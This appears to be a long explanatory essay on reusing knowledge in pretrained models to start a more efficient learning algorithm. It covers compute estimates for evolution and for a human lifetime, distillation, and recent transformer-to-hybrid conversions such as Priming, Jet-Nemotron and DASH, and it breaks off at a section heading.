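# Starting a new, efficient learning algorithm from the knowledge in existing pretrained models

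## What evolution paid for, and the proposal to take it from existing models

A learning algorithm is a procedure for changing a system in response to data. Large language models learn mainly by gradient descent. A program feeds text to a neural network, measures how badly the network predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a pretrained model, which developers can adapt to many other purposes.

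Training a language model takes a great deal of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated that reading that much would take a person about a hundred lifetimes. A person learns from one lifetime of experience and spends little of it reading. Some researchers therefore suspect that the brain runs a much more efficient learning algorithm, and that someone may find it or another as good.

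Whoever discovers the new algorithm could start it from nothing or from the knowledge in existing models, using their weights, their outputs or text they generate. The value of starting from existing models depends on what brains start with and how they came to have it.

### The cost of the search

What an animal learns is lost when it dies, but the genome survives, and natural selection alters it slightly from one generation to the next. Evolution is in this sense an outer search, a slow process that finds a learning algorithm by trying out whole learners. It also finds priors, which are what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares the pace of the two processes. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while the outer search takes one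 step. Humans lose less of their learning at death because they pass some of it on through culture.

Cotra tried to estimate how much computation each process used, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on real numbers). Cotra wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. According to the research group Epoch AI, the method treats the brain as a proof of concept, so whatever amount of computation "trained" it must be enough to train a general intelligence.

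Cotra assumed that a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP for one lifetime. The estimate for evolution starts from the first neurons, some 600 million years or roughly 10^16 seconds ago, and takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. Cotra assumed that 10^21 nematodes were alive at any time and that each nervous system performed 10^4 FLOP per second, which gives 10^25 FLOP per second for the population and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. This is 10^17 times the estimate for one lifetime.

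The larger figure is very rough. Cotra noted that simulating the DNA of the simplest ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. The estimate also leaves out the animals' environment, which a literal rerun would have to simulate. But there are good reasons to think that engineers could do far better than evolution. Population sizes depend on how many animals an environment can feed, not on what would use computation efficiently, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Cotra's comparison was AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, which would have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish if its training had been only as efficient as evolution. That training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than the estimate assigns to one second of evolution.

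Later criticism has mostly targeted the forecast that Cotra built on these figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, found that the worst error was the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%. (It also gives the evolution estimate as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's text gives 10^41.) The main point of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a defence on the blog Cold Takes, also applies to the evolution figure, which is best read as close to an upper bound. Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take more compute.

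### The argument from cost, and the reply

An argument about abruptness, meaning how large and how fast a capability gain is compared with the earlier trend, starts from these numbers. People learn quickly because they start with good priors, which evolution found through an enormous search. A machine that learns as quickly would need equivalent priors, and its developers would have to get them through another search or a long period of training. So a clever new algorithm would start in a worse position than a newborn, and its developers would spend heavily and visibly before it did anything remarkable. If this is right, it counts against forecasts like that of the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to train from scratch on a single consumer graphics chip.

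Cotra's report contains a version of the first step. Its median for the lifetime hypothesis is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the lifetime figure, partly because babies may be born with "baked-in priors" about faces, grammar, the edges of objects and physics. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to hold a similar view. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he described language models as blank slates in ways that people are not.

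The reply is that developers have already spent vast amounts of computation on pretrained models, which contain a great deal of knowledge about objects, people, tools and causes. A new algorithm could start from that knowledge and skip the computationally intensive period that was expected to slow it down.

The strength of this reply depends on what evolution supplied. One candidate is a learning rule and an architecture: how neurons connect, and how those connections change with experience. Another is a set of reward functions, built-in signals such as hunger, pain and curiosity that mark some outcomes as better than others. A third is knowledge of the world, for instance that objects hold together and fall when dropped. A pretrained model is an obvious substitute for the knowledge, but a much less obvious one for the learning rule.

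### What familiar cues are worth

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) provides some direct evidence on how much prior knowledge matters to people. The researchers built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was. They then redrew the game to remove familiar cues without changing its underlying structure or shortest path, and had a separate group of 120 people play each version.

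| What players could no longer rely on | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders working in the usual way | 3.6 | 6 |
| The look of objects as a guide to their meaning | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Seeing which surfaces one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, plus like things looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| The meaning of objects, plus seeing where objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
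| All of these visual cues at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, which suggests the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

As a control, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards played a smaller version of the game. Removing most of the cues did not significantly affect it, and it slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same feature detectors across the whole image and so has a similarity prior built into its architecture.

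Priors explain part of the human advantage. On a simpler game, people finished after about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 once the researchers had removed the meaningful textures, while the program needed about four million either way. Even the game that took people twenty minutes comes to something like 60,000 presses at the same pace. The players still understood physics and arrow keys, and they knew that games have goals. The experiment doesn't show whether this remaining knowledge accounts for the rest of the gap or whether people also have a better learning rule.

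The experiment also can't separate what people inherit from what they learn, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors that mattered most in their game appear earliest in infancy. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and of similarity at three to five months, but reliably recognize particular objects only towards the age of two. This order would fit an inborn core, but the ranking of the priors by importance is uncertain. Hiding the objects' meaning added 2.5 minutes to the game. Hiding the objects as well added another 3.4 minutes, but to a game that was already harder. Measured as a multiple of the earlier playing time, hiding meaning had the larger effect.

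Priors can also do harm. In another small game, thirty players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Which of these a language model's weights contain

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared pretraining to evolution in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy observed that a zebra runs within minutes of its birth, so evolution must build a great deal in. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet documents, which also yields a starting point with much built in, so he called pretraining "crappy evolution". Patel objected that evolution supplies the algorithm for finding knowledge more than the knowledge itself, while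 pretraining seems to do the opposite.

Patel's best evidence is the size of the genome. He put it at three gigabytes, but at two bits per letter it is about 750 megabytes, the figure in Cotra's report, which strengthens his case. That is six billion bits for a brain with at least 10^14 synapses, or less than one bit for every ten thousand connections. The genome therefore cannot list the strength of each connection, as a model's weights do. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which Patel used as an example, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, nearly two hundred times the size of the genome.

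This does not quite settle the matter, since a few bits can encode a bias that makes certain facts very easy to learn. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably little data. The zebra example seems to support him.

Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back, and said that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds circuits for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new pattern from the prompt without changing the weights. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits as a "cognitive core". Mowshowitz doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, because someone equally clever who knew far less would not think very well in practice.

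A successor would find knowledge in an existing model's weights, but a model trained on text has learned it second-hand. Text is probably a poor source for the visual and motor expectations that Dubey's players relied on.

Reward functions are harder to take from existing models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that evolution hard-coded a kind of value function, a running estimate of whether things are going well, and that emotions shape it. He was unsure whether pretraining yields the same thing. Text contains a great deal about what people want, but a description of hunger is not a signal that changes what a learner does. Somebody would have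 to connect the description to such a signal.

A pretrained model's weights mostly don't contain the learning rule. Gradient descent is in the training program and the architecture is in the code that defines the network, so copying the weights copies neither. In-context learning is a partial exception, and Karpathy thinks it may even run a small version of gradient descent inside the network. But he also compares it to working memory, and what a model learns in context does not change its weights.

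If Patel is right that evolution mainly supplied a learning rule and little knowledge, existing models can provide plenty of knowledge, but someone still has to invent the new algorithm before it can use any of it. Starting from these models therefore answers the argument from cost only for knowledge. How much work it would take to find the rule is unknown. It might not take much, since a rule that fits in a small part of the genome could be something that a few people work out at a whiteboard.

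Sutskever gave a reason to think that the learning rule matters most. People learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution cannot have prepared them for either, so perhaps they "just have better machine learning, period", as a written summary of the interview quotes him. If so, the argument from evolved priors is much weaker. Inheriting knowledge from existing models would also be less valuable, since an algorithm that good might not need it for long.

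### Three routes out of an existing model

Weight transfer starts a new model, the student, from the trained weights of an existing one, the teacher, instead of from random values. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) did this to train specialist image classifiers, each of which began as a copy of a general one. Weights are useful only in a layer of the same shape that receives the kind of input they were trained on, so a student with no similar layers can't use them. A student that replaces one component of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can keep the teacher's weights for the rest, but it then needs some further training so that the old and new parts work together.

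Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs or internal signals. In its standard form it uses the outputs alone. Hinton and colleagues argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the form could change while the knowledge stays. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a differently built network can learn. The network gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

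qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it evens the probabilities out. With p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and k for the correct answer, the loss that the student tries to reduce is

L = α · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) ln qᵢ(T)] + (1 − α) · [−ln qₖ(1)]

The first bracket is smallest when the student matches the teacher, and the second shrinks as the student gives the correct answer a higher probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the first counted much more than the second. Raising the temperature reduces the first bracket's influence on the student's weights by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies by T² to compensate.

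Suppose a teacher sees a picture of a BMW and gives 0.95 to "BMW", 0.04 to "garbage truck" and 0.01 to "carrot". The student also gives 0.95 to "BMW" but swaps the other two. On the correct label alone, both have a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and training on that label would push "garbage truck" and "carrot" down together. At a temperature of 3, the teacher's probabilities soften to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, the same values that *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives in a three-way example. The student's become 0.64, 0.14 and 0.22. With α at 0.9, the student's loss is 7.57, against 7.26 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. Reducing this difference raises "garbage truck" and lowers "carrot", so the student learns that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots, which it could not learn from the label.

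A student model can learn a surprising amount this way. In a test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of the student's training examples. They then adjusted one number to correct the student's general reluctance to answer "3", and it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

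Distillation requires the teacher and student to produce comparable outputs. The student must output probabilities, and if both are language models, they must divide text into the same tokens or use a translation between their tokens.

The remaining route is a synthetic curriculum: training data that a model or program generates, chosen or ordered to teach particular knowledge or biases. It requires only a shared input format, so any system that can read text can read a teacher's text, whatever its architecture. The further a new algorithm departs from the transformer, the fewer routes it can use, but this one always remains available. However, it provides the least information per example, since the student sees only the chosen word where distillation would give it a whole set of probabilities. The student must also do all of its own learning.

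Some people looking for a new learning algorithm don't want this help. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator and that a learner has to keep correcting itself against the real world.

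### Two questions

In 2023, Pope gave a reason to doubt that starting such an algorithm from an existing model would make the breakthrough more abrupt than starting it from nothing. Each leading model uses several times the computation of the one before, so even perfect reuse of the earlier models' computation would add little. If each model uses three times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used half as much as the newest. But this argument assumes that old and new models learn with similar efficiency. If the new algorithm needed only a thousandth of the computation, it would start from a model trained with a thousand times as much computation as its own training would use.

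The other question is whether starting from existing models would weaken or strengthen compute owners' control over AI. Compute owners are the companies and states with enough AI chips to train or serve the largest models, which currently belong to them. An efficient algorithm could weaken their position, especially if it can start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But compute owners also have the strongest models to use as teachers, and enough chips to run many copies of a new system once it exists.

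## Priming and Jet-Nemotron: a trained transformer turned into another architecture

The most direct way to reuse a model is to copy its weights into a network of a different design. In May 2026, researchers at Amazon published a method for this called Priming. It takes a trained transformer, replaces half of its attention layers with layers that store information about the text in another way, and trains the result for a relatively short time. The new model is about as capable as the old one and generates long texts roughly twice as fast. Both models learn their weights by gradient descent, so Priming isn't a new learning algorithm in the full sense. But it shows how much of a model's knowledge survives when engineers replace part of its architecture, and how much training the replacement requires.

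### Two ways to remember a text

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. A sequence mixer carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a standard transformer the mixer is attention. For every token it computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a key, which works like a label, a value, which is the content under that label, and a query, which the layer compares with the labels. At position t, the output is

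yₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢvᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

where both sums run over the tokens up to t. The product qₜ·kᵢ is large when the query matches the key, and the softmax turns these matches into shares that add up to one. The output is therefore an average of the values so far, dominated by those whose keys match best. Since a later token might need any earlier one, the model has to store every key and value, and this store grows with the text.

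A state-space layer keeps a single matrix instead, the state S, whose size never changes. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, write it as

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + vₜBₜ, yₜ = Sₜqₜ

plus a term that passes the current value straight to the output. A determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and B determines how it writes the new value in.

The two formulas look unrelated, but Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, connect them in a few lines. Suppose some function φ transforms queries and keys so that exp(q·k) is approximately φ(q)·φ(k). If we also drop the denominator, the query no longer depends on anything inside the sum and can move outside it:

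yₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(φ(kᵢ)·φ(qₜ)) = (Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ)φ(qₜ) = Sₜφ(qₜ)

The sum in brackets is a matrix of fixed size, and the layer can update it by adding vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ for each new token. This is linear attention, and it is also a state-space layer in which A keeps the whole old state and B is the transformed key. Queries, keys and values do the same jobs in both kinds of layer, so the weights that compute them in one are a sensible starting point for the other.

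Attention keeps key-value pairs separate, but linear attention adds them into a state of fixed size, so pairs with overlapping keys interfere. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. A linear attention layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), so its state is (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. It then stores 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both others. The state becomes (11, 11). Now the query (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5, and the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 15.4 instead of 10.

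Designers try to limit this damage through their choice of A and B. Mamba-2, a widely used state-space layer, shrinks the whole state slightly at each token, so that everything fades at the same rate. Gated DeltaNet also erases what the state already returns for the current key before it writes the new value:

Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here γ sets the fading and β sets the strength of the correction. With both at 1, the state in the example ends up at (7.76, 6.68). The query (0.6, 0.8) then returns 10, and (1, 0) returns 7.76, which is still wrong but much closer to the correct value of 5.

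This update is a learning rule. When γ is 1, it rearranges to Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ, which is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the state returns for kₜ and the correct value, vₜ. Karpathy suggested that in-context learning may run a version of gradient descent inside the network, and a layer with this update literally does so. Gated KalmaNet, the most elaborate layer the Amazon researchers used, solves a least-squares problem over all the keys so far, with less emphasis on old ones. Conversion therefore puts a different learning algorithm into an old model, but only for learning within a single text, because the model's weights stay the same while it reads and the next text starts with an empty state.

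### When a small state is enough

Copying weights across doesn't make the layers equivalent. We can see how far a state can imitate attention by writing the whole operation on a text of T tokens as a T × T table, where each entry is one token's contribution to the output at another. If we cut the text at some point, one block of the table describes everything that tokens before the cut contribute to outputs after it. The rank of that block, meaning the number of independent patterns in it, is the number of dimensions the state must carry across the cut. If every later token draws on the earlier ones in the same proportions, the rank is one and a running average is enough. If a hundred later tokens each look up a different earlier token, the rank is about a hundred.

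The Hankel rank is the largest of these ranks over all cuts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues adapt a classical theorem from control theory to show that, for any given text, some state-space layer with a state of this size reproduces the attention layer exactly, and no layer with a smaller state can.

The theorem allows a different layer for every text, but a model needs one layer that works for all texts. The theorem also sets no limit on how much the rank can grow as the text gets longer. Priming therefore trains a single layer to be approximately right across many texts, and it leaves attention layers that seem to have a high rank unchanged.

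### Priming, step by step

The researchers applied the method to the 8- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight transformers. Computing the Hankel rank is impractical at this scale, so to choose which layers to replace, they restricted one attention layer at a time to the most recent 2,048 tokens and measured how far the model's scores fell on tasks with long texts. If the scores barely fell, the layer probably wasn't doing long-range lookups. The layers that mattered most were 13 to 21 of 36 in the smaller model and 38 to 52 of 64 in the larger one.

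They kept the more important half of the layers as attention and replaced the rest. In a separate test on the smaller model, hybrids with attention layers chosen this way kept 89% of the transformer's score at recalling exact strings from texts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 41% for hybrids with evenly spaced attention layers.

The researchers then copied the weights that compute queries, keys and values into the new layer, along with the weights that turn its result into the layer's output. A state-space layer also has a gate with no counterpart in attention, and they started this gate from the value and output weights. The parts that control fading start from random values. Everything outside the replaced layers carries over unchanged, including all the feed-forward networks. Other conversions use much the same mapping under different names. According to *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba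 Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025), query weights go to the part of Mamba called C, key weights to B and value weights to its input.

In Qwen3, several queries also share one set of keys and values. This sharing does little harm when a model stores every key and value, but it wastes capacity in a fixed-size state. In the larger model, the researchers added a small component that lets the shared sets diverge during training.

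The copied weights are only approximately right, so the next stage is alignment. The researchers froze everything except the new layers and trained those on about 40 billion tokens, mostly web text, with the original transformer as teacher. For the final models, they compared student and teacher only at the end of the network. They also tried training each new layer to reproduce the output of the one it replaced, but the single comparison gave better results, by 0.9% with Mamba-2, 1.9% with Gated DeltaNet and 7.9% with Gated KalmaNet. They suspect that layer-by-layer matching is too strict for a layer that has only a compressed summary of the text, and that such a layer does better when it can reach the same result in a different way.

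Finally, the researchers dropped the teacher and trained the whole model to predict the next token. They trained the reasoning models first on 100 billion tokens of worked reasoning in mathematics, science, code and other areas, then on a mixture that included long documents to extend the context length to 128,000 tokens. A short last phase settled the format of the models' answers.

### The cost, and where the gain came from

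A common rule estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are mainly the model's weights. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues put their own total for a model of this size at under 150 billion:

Pretraining: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

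Conversion: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁹) = 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

The conversion used about 0.4% of the compute used for pretraining. By Cotra's figures, the pretraining compute is comparable to that of a human brain over a lifetime, and the conversion used less than a hundredth of a lifetime's worth.

These numbers slightly understate the computation the method used. The phases listed for the 8-billion-weight reasoning model add up to 168 billion tokens, not 150 billion, though that is still under half a percent. The rule also leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with each other, which is considerable in long texts. But most of the tokens went into reasoning practice that any model might benefit from. Fitting the new layers took only the 40 billion tokens of alignment, plus whatever adjustment happened during later training.

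The larger hybrid beat Alibaba's released Qwen3-32B by an average of 3.8 points across eight reasoning tests. The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B the same end-to-end training without changing its architecture, and this control changes how to interpret the hybrid's lead.

| Model | Average of eight tests | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | IFBench (following instructions) | BFCL v3 (using software tools) |
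|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B as released | 59.2 | 70.0 | 32.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-32B after the same further training | 64.1 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 69.3 |
| Hybrid made by Priming | 63.0 | 81.7 | 48.2 | 66.3 |

The further training added 4.9 points to the unmodified transformer, which served as the control. The hybrid scored 1.1 points lower than the control, or 1.7%, which the paper's summary reports as about 1%. The standard error is around half a point, but the hybrid scored lower on all eight tests, so the loss is probably real. All of the improvement over the released model therefore came from the new training data, and the new architecture slightly reduced it. Without the control, the improvement would have seemed to come from the hybrid's design.

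Extra data doesn't always have this effect. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) describes similar conversions of small Llama models and includes the same kind of check. Training the original models on the mathematical data used for the conversion made almost no difference to their scores. The check is therefore needed each time someone claims that a converted model beats its source.

The architecture made generation faster, but it did not make the model much more capable. At 128,000 tokens, the larger hybrid generated text about twice as fast as the transformer on the same chips, because it needs roughly half as much memory per text and the chips can work on more texts at once. When both models made many attempts at the AIME problems in parallel, the hybrid reached a given number of correct answers up to 1.6 times as fast. This would be useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns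 from its own successful attempts and the time it takes to produce them limits progress.

### Cheaper conversions and lost recall

Other groups have used far less training data. MOHAWK, which Aviv Bick and colleagues published in 2024, turned a transformer with 1.3 billion weights into a Mamba-2 model using about 3 billion tokens. The Mamba-2 model first learns to match the transformer's attention tables, then the output of each layer, and then the final predictions. *Llamba* (2025) extends this method to Meta's Llama 3 family, at up to 8 billion weights. Each Llamba model learned from the Llama model of its own size until it stopped improving, and then from a Llama with 70 billion weights.

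Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights using only 350 to 700 million tokens. They copied the attention weights, used 100 million tokens to train each new layer to match its counterpart, then trained the whole student by distillation, with a final stage on longer texts. The 72-billion-weight conversion cost less than $2,000. By the same rule as before, training a model of that size on 700 million tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one twenty-fourth of Priming's figure for a model one-ninth the size. An individual could afford this, but only because Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining and released the weights.

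These conversions remove attention entirely. Goldstein and colleagues compared several by the share of the teacher's score that the student keeps, after subtracting the score expected from random guessing from both. For example, if guessing earns 25%, the teacher scores 70% and the student scores 60%, the student has kept 35/45, or 78%. The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, were as follows.

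| Conversion | Training tokens | Share of the teacher's MMLU score kept |
|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK | 3–5 billion | none (below guessing) |
| Llamba | 8–12 billion | 83.7% |
| RADLADS | 0.35–0.7 billion | 92.4% |

The comparison is rough because the teachers differ, but more tokens don't guarantee a better conversion. Goldstein and colleagues credit the choice of layer, the training data and the learning rates. They also guessed that most of a model's knowledge is stored in its feed-forward networks and in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and deliberately changed those parts slowly.

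The losses show up when the model has to use a long text. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converted a transformer with a billion weights into a model with no attention layers. The student's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among at each step, was 14.01, against 13.86 for the teacher. But the student still did worse than the teacher on tasks that depend on recalling something from earlier in the text. Most tokens are predictable from their neighbours, so a model can lose a lot of earlier information with little effect on its perplexity. Goldstein and colleagues saw a related problem in a converted reasoning model, which benefited less than its teacher from reasoning at greater length.

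Part of the trouble is that ordinary distillation trains the student to predict the next token only in text it didn't generate. When it later generates its own, an early mistake enters the state and affects every token that follows, and the student hasn't been trained to recover from this. Raje and colleagues therefore added a stage in which the student generates the text and is trained towards the teacher's probabilities for each token. They started with passages of 512 tokens and doubled the length whenever progress stalled, up to 32,000.

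They tried this on two open-weight models with 4 and 7 billion weights, keeping a quarter of the attention layers and using a total of 3 billion training tokens. The students matched their teachers at finding a planted fact in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and kept 83% and 93% of their teachers' scores in mathematical reasoning. The best of six earlier methods had kept 68% of its teacher's retrieval score and 66% of its reasoning score. Much of what earlier conversions lost was therefore recoverable with little training. It is harder to say how much, because finding one planted fact is about the easiest test of recall, and the students still had nine full attention layers to use for it.

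The results suggest that a model's knowledge is partly separate from its way of using a text. The conversions preserve knowledge better than recall from a text, so they produce nearly the reverse of Karpathy's "cognitive core".

### Searching for designs on inherited weights

Testing a new architecture normally means pretraining a model with it, which few organisations can afford at a useful scale. If most of the knowledge carries over from an existing model, a researcher can test only the part that changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also used Priming for this purpose, building 8-billion-weight hybrids that differed only in their state-space layers. On long texts, Gated KalmaNet scored 48.6, Gated DeltaNet 48.4 and Mamba-2 47.0. This order matches the mathematical prediction, though the gap between the top two is negligible. On reasoning tests the gap was wider, at 56.8 against 55.1.

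In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) built their method around such testing. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, froze its feed-forward networks and searched for better mixers to put between them.

Jet-Nemotron first searched for the layers that should keep full attention. Each layer was given a linear alternative alongside its attention, and training switched at random between the two, so that many combinations could then be scored without training each one. Only two or three layers were critical for retrieval, and two others for multiple-choice questions. The next step compared existing linear layers in the remaining positions, and Gated DeltaNet did best overall. Jet-Nemotron then introduced its own layer, JetBlock, which adds a filter that adapts to the input. The last step varied this layer's dimensions while holding its memory use constant. The whole search raised accuracy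 over the starting design by 5.3 points on MMLU, 8.4 in mathematics and 7.8 in retrieval.

The usual figure for the amount of training is 200 billion tokens, 50 billion for each of the four steps. This seems to count each step only once, judging by the compute figures that Gu and colleagues report. A single run of 50 billion tokens took 0.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Comparing the existing layers took five times as much compute and varying the dimensions took nine times as much, which fits the five layers they trained and the nine sets of dimensions they list. With the other two steps, that makes sixteen runs and about 800 billion tokens, for a total of 12.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and some 10,200 hours of chip time. A typical run lasted about twenty hours on their 32 chips. Many research groups could afford this, though very few could afford to pretrain sixteen language models to compare them.

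After a further 400 billion tokens of training, the finished Jet-Nemotron-2B scored 60.8 on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3 of Alibaba's newer Qwen3-1.7B. It also generated text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B when the input was 64,000 tokens long, though most of that speedup comes from Qwen3-1.7B's high memory use. Jet-Nemotron-2B was about twelve times as fast as its own source model.

Gu and colleagues also ran a control, in which they continued training the source model on the same data. It scored 56.7 on MMLU, compared with 59.6 for Jet-Nemotron-2B. Unlike in Priming, the converted model outscored the control, but it has about 2 billion weights to the source's 1.5 billion, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

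Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, made the placement step far cheaper. Their method gives every layer three candidates: full attention, attention limited to the last 512 tokens, and Gated DeltaNet. During the search, a layer's output is a blend of all three,

output = p₁ · full + p₂ · window + p₃ · linear

where the shares p add up to one. Since the shares can vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them directly, and every other weight in the model stays frozen. The search minimises

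L = (difference from the teacher's output probabilities) + λ × (cost of attention)

in which full attention costs 1 per layer, the window 0.125 and the linear layer nothing. A larger λ gives a cheaper design. The search gradually sharpens the shares, keeps the largest one in each layer and discards the other candidates.

One DASH search uses 12.3 million tokens and takes about twenty minutes on a single chip. Chen and colleagues ran about fifty searches to arrive at their reported designs, which adds up to less than a billion tokens and about 17 hours of chip time. Preparing the linear layers took another 100 million tokens, and training each final model took 600 million. Since DASH decides only where each kind of layer goes, the fair comparison is with the matching step of Jet-Nemotron's search, which took 50 billion tokens and 808 hours of chip time.

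DASH's designs scored higher than those from earlier methods on RULER, a test of finding and tracking information in a text. With texts of 4,096 tokens, the three DASH models scored 73.6, 87.6 and 91.4, ordered from least attention kept to most. The best earlier ways of choosing layers gave 70.8, 86.3 and 90.6 with similar compute, and even spacing gave 44.1, 69.0 and 80.3. Chen and colleagues also note that the two DASH models with more attention beat Jet-Nemotron-2B, which scored 83.9; the third scored ten points below it. This comparison is weak evidence about which search is better, because the models differ in size, source and training, and Jet-Nemotron-2B has only two full attention layers.

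### Designs close to the teacher's

A search that starts from a transformer may find only designs that resemble one. The loss in DASH builds in this bias by penalising any departure from the teacher's predictions. Chen and colleagues note that without the cost term, the loss would favour full attention, the layer that is already there. DASH also chooses among three previously known kinds of layer. Jet-Nemotron's search could produce a new layer, but that layer had to work between feed-forward networks that had been trained to process the output of attention.

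Gu and colleagues concede that their designs may not be the best for training from scratch. They argue that the search still helps rule out bad designs, because a design that fails on inherited weights is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. This seems reasonable for close relatives of the transformer. Gated DeltaNet did best in their comparison of existing layers, and Alibaba has since used it in its Qwen3.5 models.

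But there is also evidence against using conversion to filter designs. Goldstein and colleagues first tried to convert transformers into RWKV-6, an established recurrent design, and got disappointing results until they changed how it handles its state. They also found that some components that seem important in pretraining made little or no difference in conversion. So designs can rank differently in the two settings, and a conversion test may reject one that would have done well if it had learned its own feed-forward networks from the start. This risk presumably increases with distance from the transformer. Priming's alignment results also suggest this, since the layers with the most capacity of their own gained the most when the researchers stopped making them imitate attention layer by layer.

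The limitation is more serious for a new learning algorithm. All of these searches vary the architecture but still train the weights by gradient descent. They take little compute because nearly everything else stays frozen. DASH, for example, needs only twenty minutes because it adjusts a few numbers per layer. A new rule for changing the weights would affect every part of the network, so a researcher could still start from the old weights but could not test the rule while holding them fixed.

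## SpikingBrain: a brain-inspired model built from Qwen

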